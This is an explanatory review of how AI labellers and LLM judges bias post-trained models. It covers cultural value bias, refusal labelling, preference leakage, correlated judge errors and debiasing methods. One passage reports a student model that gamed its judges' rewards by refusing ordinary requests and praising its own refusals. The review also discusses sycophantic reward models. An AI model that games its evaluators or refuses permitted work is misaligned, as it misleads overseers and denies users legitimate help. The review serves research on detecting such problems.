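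A model's survey answers may also be a poor guide to how it advises users or judges answers. Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to general questionnaires only weakly predicted their priorities in concrete situations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) therefore analysed the advice that three models gave in personal dilemmas and compared it with survey data from ten countries. The paper interprets the results for Japan, which ran against the general pattern, as evidence against a universal individualist bias and as a sign that the models had learned stereotypes. However, two language models rated the advice, so the ratings may partly reflect the raters' own cultural leanings.

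Different methods can give opposite results. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier findings that models' opinions resemble those of educated, wealthy and left-leaning people, whereas the opinions of Elle's reward models were closest to those of less educated Southerners. Scoring fixed answers with a reward model avoids noise from random seeds, but the result still depends on how the questions are worded and how the researcher converts scores into opinions. The evidence supports a broad lean towards self-expression in what models say about themselves. To learn whose judgement enters the training data, a developer would have to compare the labeller's choices with those of several groups of people on the same pairs.

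### Refusals on cultural questions

Safety training can stop a model from expressing any view, and faulty refusal labels can make this seem more common than it is. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive subjects, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, compared with 12.4% of harmless ones.

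A small language model, Gemma-3-4B, classified which responses were refusals. Three people checked 500 responses it had labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27.2%) contained substantive answers. In a typical example, the answering model wrote that it had no specific data but would estimate 3 if it had to. The annotators agreed almost perfectly with one another, so these were mostly clear errors.

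The researchers extended the correction to all the answers, using a rule they had validated on this sample. For FANAR-1.9B, a model specialised in Arabic, the extra refusals on sensitive questions fell from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9. The average over all 26 models fell only from 7.3 points to 6.2. The judge's errors were a labelling bias rather than noise, because they were concentrated in a few models that wrote long, hedged answers. Without the human check, FANAR would have looked like one of the most restrictive models in the study. A developer who used the same judge to train a model to refuse less would penalise cautious estimates as though they were refusals.

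Zahraei and colleagues argue that many of the genuine refusals conceal knowledge the model has. They measured the probabilities the model assigned to the possible survey answers at the moment it refused. On sensitive questions, these hidden answers matched the surveys slightly better than the models' open answers did, with an average score of 0.718 compared with 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match. They call this the alignment veto. The difference was somewhat larger after they removed mislabelled refusals. It did not appear in the average scores for a broader set of 222 questions, so the effect may be limited to the subjects that safety training targets most directly.

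OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it still gave did not become less accurate. Preference labels may explain the increase during DPO, but they can't explain the whole rise, because the final stage used rewards that a program can check. The study did not compare labellers.

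### What students learn from one-sided labels

The most direct evidence that a labeller's cultural judgement affects the student comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same starting model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the students' results on cultural tests, while their scores on a translated general benchmark accounted for less than 10%. The reward models also differed in size, base model and training data, so better cultural judgement may not be the only cause. Much of the testing measured what the students knew about cultures, which does not show whether they give those cultures' values any weight.

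Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied values more directly, using everyday dilemmas with two answers that represent opposite sides of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 by imitation, and also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF.

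With imitation, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference also appeared in subjects left out of training and in answers the models wrote in their own words. At first the models could still answer from the opposite point of view when told to, but they lost much of this ability as training continued or the KL penalty weakened. When prompts failed to steer them on multiple-choice questions, they gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested.

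Models that failed to take the other side when instructed had usually lost the ability to recognise which answer expressed that view. Unwillingness explained only a small share of the failures. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the ability to take the other side, while mostly preserving the models' default view. One-sided labels can therefore damage a model without affecting its ordinary answers in any visible way. If such a model is later used as a labeller, instructing it to judge from another culture's point of view may work less well.

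Dierking and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, and in most experiments every label favoured the same side. Real labellers favour one side less consistently, so the experiments show what one-sided labels can do, but not how one-sided an AI labeller's choices are. A more realistic test would have one model label the same pairs twice, with a persona from a different community each time, and train a student model on each set of labels. Comparing the students' default advice, and how well each can take the other side, would show how much of a persona a student picks up from the labels.

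### One standard, several models or a steerable one

Researchers disagree about what a developer should do once it knows that groups want different answers. One argument for applying a single standard everywhere is that post-training exists to make behaviour predictable. A single standard can also protect people whose own society is divided about their rights. Some of the sensitive questions in the Middle East study concern domestic violence and homosexuality, and a model that matched a national survey on these would adopt the majority's view of a minority. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should do so, but they object that developers currently make the choice implicitly, without consulting the communities concerned.

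Developers could instead train a separate reward model for each group. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, do this for countries with a method called SCPO. It starts with a general reward model and preference labels from people in one country. It first discards pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's annotators, since these teach it little about the country. Each remaining pair gets the weight

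W = min(1, exp[(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/T])

where r is the general model's score, y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose, y⁻ is the rejected one, and T controls how sharply the weights fall. With T = 1, a pair on which the general model favours the rejected answer by 0.1 has a weight of 0.90, and one on which it does so by 3 has a weight of 0.05. The method thus learns mainly from mild disagreements and treats strong ones as possible mistakes or extreme views.

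The researchers tested SCPO on seven countries, using people's ratings of conversations with language models. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the reward model agreed with annotators from each country.

| Reward model and country | Before training | All of the country's pairs | Weighting only | SCPO | SCPO, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 67.7 | 63.4 |
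| OpenAssistant, average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3, average | 62.6 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 61.8 |

The reported gain of up to 7 points is for Mexico, compared with ordinary training on all the Mexican pairs. The average gain was about one point for the older OpenAssistant model, and the full method did slightly worse than ordinary training for the newer Tülu 3 model. The method's clearest advantage is that it needs only a third to a half of the data. Oh and colleagues used English conversations, had little more than 20 participants from some countries, and did not train a student model on the resulting scores.

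SCPO's weights also limit how well it can represent a minority. If people in a country firmly reject an answer that the general model rates highly, the method gives that disagreement little weight. Oh and colleagues intend this to protect against harmful or extreme preferences, but the size of a disagreement doesn't show whether it comes from prejudice, carelessness or sincere conviction. Treating a country as one culture also repeats the problem of unequal groups, because a model for Chile can override the preferences of a Chilean minority in the same way that a global model overrides Chile's.

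A steerable model would remove the need to sort users by country. Dierking and colleagues describe an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default, but stops when it learns that the user is vegan. This works only if the model knows the user's views and has kept the ability to act on them. Yao and colleagues add that personal preferences don't settle how to behave in social situations, where other people's expectations matter too. They propose cultural communities as a level between one universal standard and full personalisation, and aim to match the range of judgements within each community. They would also ask people directly which values should take priority, because someone may choose an answer for its fluency or helpfulness despite disagreeing with its values.

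A single model can also represent disagreement by varying its answers. Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer specify how often each view should appear, then train the student to maximise reward while staying close to those shares. In their solution, training still favours the better answers within each view, but the more popular view no longer displaces the other. With a target of 60 to 40, the student in the example about working abroad would recommend the job about 60% of the time, even at λ = 10.

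An LLM judge has to identify which view each answer expresses, so labelling bias can return at this step. If the judge mistook a tenth of the answers recommending the job for advice to stay, a student that appeared to meet the target would actually recommend the job 67% of the time. Varying the advice also means two users with the same question may get opposite recommendations for reasons unrelated to their lives. An answer that sets out both views would avoid this, but a labeller that prefers confident answers may rate it lower.

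Even with steering, developers still need to choose a default, since many users will never describe their values. The recognition experiment suggests that developers can treat the default and the model's ability to depart from it as separate problems. They could keep firm limits on harmful advice, choose a default openly for questions of value, and test whether the model can still follow a user who disagrees with that default.

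## Why a biased model can still score well

Developers often use language models both to label a student model's training data and to judge the trained student. If the judge shares the labeller's biases, it scores the student higher for having absorbed them, even if people see no improvement.

The labeller with a 60% preference for offers of further help produces a student that, at λ = 10, makes the offer in 94% of its answers, compared with 20% for the starting model. If people find the two models' answers equally good and don't care about the offer, each model wins half the comparisons. A judge with the labeller's preference picks the student 57% of the time, because in three-quarters of the comparisons only the student's answer contains the offer. If the majority of 32 votes from this judge decides each comparison, the student wins 77% of them. A real improvement in quality could produce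 the same win rates.

### When a second judge agrees with the first

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a second judge's scores would reveal that a student model had only learned to score well with the judge used in its training. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers. These small judges then supplied the rewards for training students, most of which eventually earned nearly the maximum score from them. When the small judge scored answers without reasoning first, the reference judge's scores for the student rose and then fell, which exposed the problem.

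When the small judges had also learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, the scores the reference judge gave kept rising. One 8-billion-parameter student won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. But when the researchers read about 100 of its answers, they found it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that praised the refusal. The reference judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might have detected this.

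The small judges' agreement with the reference judge would not have predicted this difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a judge that used rubrics but did not reason scored 0.897, and one that reasoned scored 0.893. Of the models trained with these two judges, only those trained with the reasoning judge fooled the reference judge.

### Preference leakage

The student in that experiment had found a way to deceive its judges. A judge can also favour a student simply because it is related to the model that supplied the student's training data, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call preference leakage. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness:

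- The judge and the data supplier are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so usually share an architecture and much of their pretraining data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers, starting from either Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-14B. They used versions without instruction tuning so that the students had not already learned another model's style. The models that had supplied the data then judged the students against each other in pairs on Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

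Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives student i, where each student has the same letter as the model that supplied its data. The preference leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ · [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

where AVG(i, j) is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student. Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student only 36.8%. The two averages are 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's, and the score is 18.4%.

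Without ties, the formula simplifies to d/[4m(1 − m)], where d is the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student and m is their average. For evenly matched students, the denominator is close to 1, so the score is roughly the difference in percentage points, here 18.3. The table gives the scores averaged over both benchmarks and includes a later test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

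| Pair of data suppliers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The score measures how far two judges differ, so it can't show which of them is biased. To find out, three people compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least, relative to the majority verdicts of these three people. A score near zero doesn't prove that both judges are fair, because if GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overrate the same style by the same amount, their win rates match and the score is zero.

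The preference weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that supplied the training data. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the same model supplied the data and judged. It was still 19.3% to 22.3% when each of these students had written the training data for a new student, so the preference persisted through a second round of training. When the judge was a different model from the data supplier's family, the score was 8.9% for closely related models and 2.8% for older ones.

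When the related model supplied only preference labels, the score was only 5.2%, about a fifth of the figure for students that imitated the models' answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on answers written by people, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two answers to each prompt, and then trained a student on each set of choices with DPO. The low score fits the observation that labels pass on less information than text. But the result comes from a single pair of models, and rewording the judges' instructions in the main experiment changed one score from 28.7% to 38.7%. Many pipelines also fine-tune the student on the chosen answers before DPO, so the student learns from imitation as well as from labels.

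### Why preference leakage is hard to detect

Preventing models from judging their own answers may not remove preference leakage, because the student that wrote the answers has a different name and often a different architecture from the judge. To rule out leakage, an outsider would need to know which models supplied the student's data, which developers rarely disclose.

The judges don't seem able to identify answers from student models trained on their data. When Li and colleagues tested them, their accuracy was between 41% and 53%, about what guessing would give. But a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the students' answers do carry traces of the model that supplied their training data.

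Some of these traces are stylistic. In a repeat of the test with a newer Gemini judge, another model rewrote the answers while keeping their content. Removing distinctive style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers, but the score should have changed much less if the judgments depended only on content.

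The effect on public rankings is less certain. Three Vicuna models, trained on GPT models' answers, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. A difference this small could easily have other causes, such as the different questions used in the two rankings.

### How 80% agreement can hide a one-sided error

Developers usually defend an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. The table below uses invented numbers to compare two judges, each shown the same 100 pairs of responses from a student model and its starting model. People prefer the student's response in 50 pairs and the starting model's in the other 50.

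| | Judge A picks student | Judge A picks starting model | Judge B picks student | Judge B picks starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer student | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| People prefer starting model | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 70 | 30 |

Both judges agree with people 80% of the time, and both have a Cohen's kappa of 0.6. Judge A's errors cancel out, so it reports the correct win rate of 50%. All of judge B's errors favour the student, and it reports 70%. In general,

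judge's win rate = people's win rate + share of errors favouring the student − share of errors against it

Agreement depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, while the error in the win rate depends on their difference. A developer who has already collected human verdicts can calculate both without collecting more data.

Real errors can be one-sided in this way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. In 51% of the confusions on these items, the wrong answer was "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the full set.

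### A case: what a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, and their conclusion depends on an LLM judge. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first by fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then with DPO. For helpfulness, $1,000 could buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs labelled by Qwen-3-32B. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers on 2,048 prompts against reference answers from the test set.

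Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget between $100 and $1,000. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, which paid for 10,000 pairs. At that price, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data never caught up. Mixtures that spent 95% to 99% of $13,000 on human data generally did worse than the better of the two sources alone. On summarization, for example, Llama won 52% to 56% of comparisons with a mixture, 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

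The judge and the labeller come from different developers, so none of the three kinds of relatedness obviously applies. A preference for long answers can't explain the result either, because students trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers than those trained on human data. The judge's scores also reflected at least one fault in synthetic training. When the budget for Olmo's helpfulness data rose to $1,000, the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, and its win rate fell from 88% to 79%.

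On summarization, however, the labeller and the judge had similar instructions. Both had to assess coverage, accuracy and coherence, and to give less weight to polished prose. The synthetic labels used to train the students therefore reflected nearly the same criteria as the test. This is an advantage if users want such summaries, but it makes the test less independent of the labels.

In the paper's human checks, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 66% to 78% of the time, which sets a rough limit on how much the judge could have favoured synthetic training. On summarization, it disagreed with them in 28% of comparisons on average. If this rate holds for every student, one-sided errors could account for Llama's 13-point advantage with synthetic data over $13,000 of human data. For that to happen, about 73% of the disagreements about the synthetic student would have to favour it, while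 those about the other student split evenly.

The disagreements could not account for synthetic data's much larger advantage at low budgets. With up to $1,000 of human data, Llama's win rate on summarization stayed close to zero. Even if every disagreement favoured the student trained on synthetic data and hurt the one trained on human data, the two effects together would explain at most 56 points of the gap to 72%. The finding that a few hundred dollars go further on synthetic data is therefore safer than the finding that human data never catches up on summarization.

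These figures do not show that the judge was biased. The two researchers often disagreed about the summaries, so many of the judge's disagreements with them may be differences of opinion with no consistent direction. Counting how many disagreements went each way would not have settled the question, because there were only 50 comparisons per task. About 14 of them would be disagreements, and an unbiased judge would produce a split of 10 to 4 or more uneven in about 18% of such samples. With 500 comparisons, a split of 100 to 40 would be clear evidence of bias.

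### Tests on the judge

A developer can use pairs of answers that differ in one feature to test the judge as well as the labeller. If the judge and labeller both prefer the version with an offer of help and people don't, the developer can recalculate the student's win rate using only comparisons in which both answers or neither contain the offer. In the example at the start of this section, the win rate falls from 57% to 50%.

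Such tests can reveal differences that an overall agreement rate does not show. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed which features predicted four judges' choices and found that three favoured longer answers, while Skywork did not. Many judges can also share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the length of the text, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

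Another test keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which examines medical answers, calculates

B = score from the answer's own model − average score from the other judges

Differences in quality between answers can't affect B, because every judge scores the same text. To test for preference leakage, a developer can use the student's labeller as the judge in place of the model that wrote the answer. A generally lenient labeller would also produce a positive B, so the developer should subtract the usual difference between its scores and the other judges' scores on answers by unrelated models. B still can't detect a preference that all the judges share, because it cancels out when their scores are compared.

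### How much unrelated judges help

A judge from another family protects against biases specific to the labeller's family, but models from different families also make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across developers. When one model's answers served as the answer key, less accurate models were overrated because mistakes they shared with that model were marked correct. A strong judge can overrate a small student for the same reason.

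Recent judges also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) collected 84 of the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written judgements. Judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated 96.0% of these errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Human raters disagreed on most of the items that several of them rated, so some of the "errors" may be defensible opinions.

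Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five LLM judges rated answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the judges' scores correlated with one another at about 0.35, nearly the same as the correlation between people's scores, but they correlated with people's scores at only 0.21 and 0.24. On a criterion with verifiable requirements, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people. Averaging the judges' scores brought the result closer to what the judges had in common but no closer to people's ratings.

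A simple formula describes how little a large panel can add. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their majority is worth roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent votes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges supplied about two effective votes by this kind of measure. Choosing the members well helped somewhat. Replacing at most two members of a small panel of the most accurate judges increased its diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved its accuracy.

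### Human checks and trait rates

Human verdicts are most informative where the labeller and an unrelated judge disagree, since at least one of them must differ from the human verdict. But a bias they share appears in comparisons where they agree, so human annotators also need to check a random sample of those. The annotators should not know which model wrote an answer or what the labeller and the judge decided. The developer can then count how many of the judge's errors favour each student.

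*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares an LLM judge's ratings with those of three people who scored work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. The three raters didn't know which model had been used. The judge's ratings were 0.33 points higher than theirs for GPT and 0.15 higher for Claude. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but this doesn't rule out a small bias towards GPT.

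The comparison must also measure judges and people in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the judges' correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 against individual raters to 0.52 against the average of three raters. Using the average would have made the judges look better than a typical person only because an average contains less noise.

Counting how often a trait appears before and after training measures the change without relying on the judge's preferences. A program can count offers of help, list items or unfinished answers. For traits that are harder to detect, a model can answer a narrow factual question about each text. Counting refusals of ordinary requests would have revealed the bias in the student model that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 rated so highly.

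A changed rate does not prove that the labeller caused the change or that people mind it. To find the cause, a developer can train a second student on the same pairs with different labels and compare the rates. People can judge whether the trait is an improvement by comparing answers that differ only in that trait. Counts cover only traits that someone thought to look for, so the developer also has to read a random sample of the student's answers, which is how Liu and colleagues found the refusals.

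## How labels can be corrected, and what each correction costs

A developer who finds that a labeller favours long answers can improve the labels, change the reward model that learns from them, or change the objective that trains the student. Other precautions, such as restarting each round from the original model, limit the damage without removing the error. Every correction has a drawback. Some need a lot of human effort, some work only for biases the developer can already name, and some can make the student worse when the labeller is often wrong.

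### Better labels from people and models together

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used people and language models to decide which of the existing labels to trust. A language model first described each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Human annotators then judged a small share of the pairs. They used search engines and language models for help, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers call these judgments gold labels.

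They used the gold labels to find a reward model's weak spots. For each gold pair, they fetched k similar pairs that nobody had checked, where

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up

The researchers added eight new pairs for each pair that the reward model got wrong, and one for each pair where it gave the human choice a 90% probability. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the researchers automatically checked tens of millions of further labels using language models and two reward models, one trained only on human-verified labels.

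To compare methods, they had each one relabel the gold pairs.

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures are biased towards the combined methods, because people working with language models also produced the gold labels. A method that agrees with those labels 93% of the time isn't necessarily correct that often.

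The reward models trained on the labels provide better evidence. In the first round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds of filtering, the score was 74.2 without human guidance and 79.0 with it. Reversing the labels that the guided process had rejected, instead of discarding those pairs, raised the score to 83.0. Without human guidance, reversing labels hardly helped.

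The help annotators received mattered more than their unaided opinions. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Those who also had the description of the pair improved it by 1.1 points, and those with the full set of tools improved it by 3.2.

The work took about nine months. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. Liu and colleagues suggest planning with $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided model label and $0.01 for an automatic check. At those prices, $50,000 could buy 50,000 human labels, 300,000 model labels and a million checks together. But at the team's pace, the human labels would take four to six months, so time may be a tighter limit than money.

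Even after this much curation, the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models that Fein and colleagues tested still favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 43% of cases. Combining several language models cancels only the biases on which they differ.

Curation can also remove legitimate disagreement. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, followed a guideline for each pair and discarded any they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels more consistent but may lose minority preferences.

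### Retraining on pairs that break the pattern

If a reward model has learned to favour jargon, a developer can add training pairs in which the answer with jargon loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it and kept the chosen answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary human comparisons.

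Averaged over five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs. The gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The improvement came from only three of the five features. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not overvalued these two features, so the new pairs made them undervalue both. The biased answer lost in every added pair, which teaches a reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it.

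A balanced dataset avoids this problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*Making Bias Non-Predictive*, 2026) trained language models on multiple-choice questions that included an invented claim about which answer most people choose. The claim pointed to the right answer half the time, so following it gave no advantage. They rewarded the models for correct answers, penalised them for following a false claim and gave no extra reward for agreeing with a true one.

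The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model under misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3% on subjects left out of training. The training used only claims about majorities, but the model also became less sensitive to appeals to authority and irrelevant information. Position bias shrank but did not disappear. On the validation questions, accuracy rose from 41% to 63% when the correct answer came second, compared with 88% when it came first.

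The method needs questions with known answers, because the developer has to know which claims are false. Such questions are easy to find in mathematics, but there is no known answer to which of two condolence letters is better. Wang and colleagues tested only questions with a right answer, so it is unclear whether the method would also make the judge more independent in matters of taste.

### Removing a bias from the reward model's calculations

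Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. Before it outputs a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that reflects length, the researchers averaged h over wordy correct answers and subtracted the average over concise correct answers to the same questions. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction p. They then replaced h with

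h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets how much of this to remove. With α = 1, the representation no longer varies along p, and the reward model computes its score from what is left.

The developer can apply the method without knowing whether the reward model favours or penalises long answers. In the oldest model, which favoured them, the correlation between length and reward on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a newer model that had penalised long answers, the same method raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. It also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt in all five models and the effect of answer position in three of them.

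The corrections had little effect on accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after either the length or the position correction and did not change after the doubt correction. The researchers' formal test ruled out only a loss of five points or more, and five points is about the spread among the top five models on that benchmark. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

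Too strong a correction can remove useful information. Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how closely a reward model's preferred confidence level matched its accuracy. With the correction strength α set to 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. With α = 0.5, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. A developer therefore needs some questions with known answers to choose α for each model.

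Sycophancy and the preference for particular models' styles persisted. The researchers could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with correct ones or causing other problems, apparently because no single direction separates the two kinds of agreement.

### A penalty that stops a trait from growing

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty from its scores during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement with false beliefs from becoming more frequent than in the starting model. The result applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks.

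Training multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(λr) over the starting model's answers with and without it. Subtracting c from the reward of every answer with the trait multiplies m₁ by exp(−λc). The odds stay the same if this brings m₁ down to m₀, so the penalty is

c = max(0, (1/λ) · ln(m₁/m₀))

This penalty produces the student closest to the ordinary student, as measured by KL divergence, of all those that show the trait no more often than the starting model. It doesn't change the relative probabilities of two answers that both have the trait, or of two that both lack it, so training can still favour better answers within each group.

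If offers of further help bring a bonus of 0.41 and quality is otherwise equal, the penalty is 0.41 for every λ. In general, the penalty depends on λ. In the earlier case, where all answers with the trait score 1, while 95% of the others score 0 and 5% score 5, the penalty is 0.59 at λ = 0.2. It is zero at λ = 1, because the excellent answers without the trait already make the trait rarer.

The labeller can be biased even when the penalty is zero, because its bonus may be slowing the decline of a trait that makes answers worse. The penalty can also hold back a change that people would welcome. If good answers contain more offers than poor ones, offers should become somewhat more frequent as quality improves, but the constraint prevents this.

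The calculation also requires a reliable detector of the trait. Suppose the detector misses one offer in five, and the starting model makes offers in 20% of its answers. With a penalty of 0.41 on the detected offers and λ = 10, 76% of the student's answers would contain an offer, compared with 94% without the penalty. The detector would miss almost all of the remaining offers.

For sycophancy, the developer must also know which prompts contain a false belief, and mild endorsement can be hard to tell from neutrality. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own minimal penalty, so whether it preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty is unknown.

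### Measuring the labeller's error and subtracting it

All the methods above except curation require the developer to identify a bias first. Xia and colleagues' debiased DPO requires a sample of pairs that both people and the labeller have judged.

Suppose AI labels favour the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, labelled by both AI and people, the AI favours the longer answer 68% of the time and people do so 55% of the time. The AI therefore overstates people's preference for longer answers by about 13 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 13 = 57%.

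Human labels alone would have given an estimate of 55%, so the correction is worthwhile only if the 57% estimate is more precise. The table shows the standard error, which measures how much each estimate would typically vary from sample to sample.

| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 2.2 points |
| Corrected, AI and people disagree on 15% of pairs | 1.7 points |
| Corrected, AI and people disagree on 30% of pairs | 2.4 points |

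The AI's bias is 13 points in both corrected cases. The cases differ in the number of errors in the other direction, which cancel out in the average but make the measured difference less certain. At 15% disagreement, the correction helps as much as adding about 360 human labels. Above roughly 25%, the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels. A partial adjustment is safer. At 30% disagreement, applying only 40% of the two-point adjustment gives 55.8%, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

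Debiased DPO applies the same subtraction to the training loss. With N pairs labelled only by the AI and n pairs labelled by both, it minimises

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)]

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. The left-hand sum runs over the AI-labelled pairs and the other over the doubly labelled ones. The difference in brackets is zero wherever the AI and the person agree, so only disagreements correct the student.

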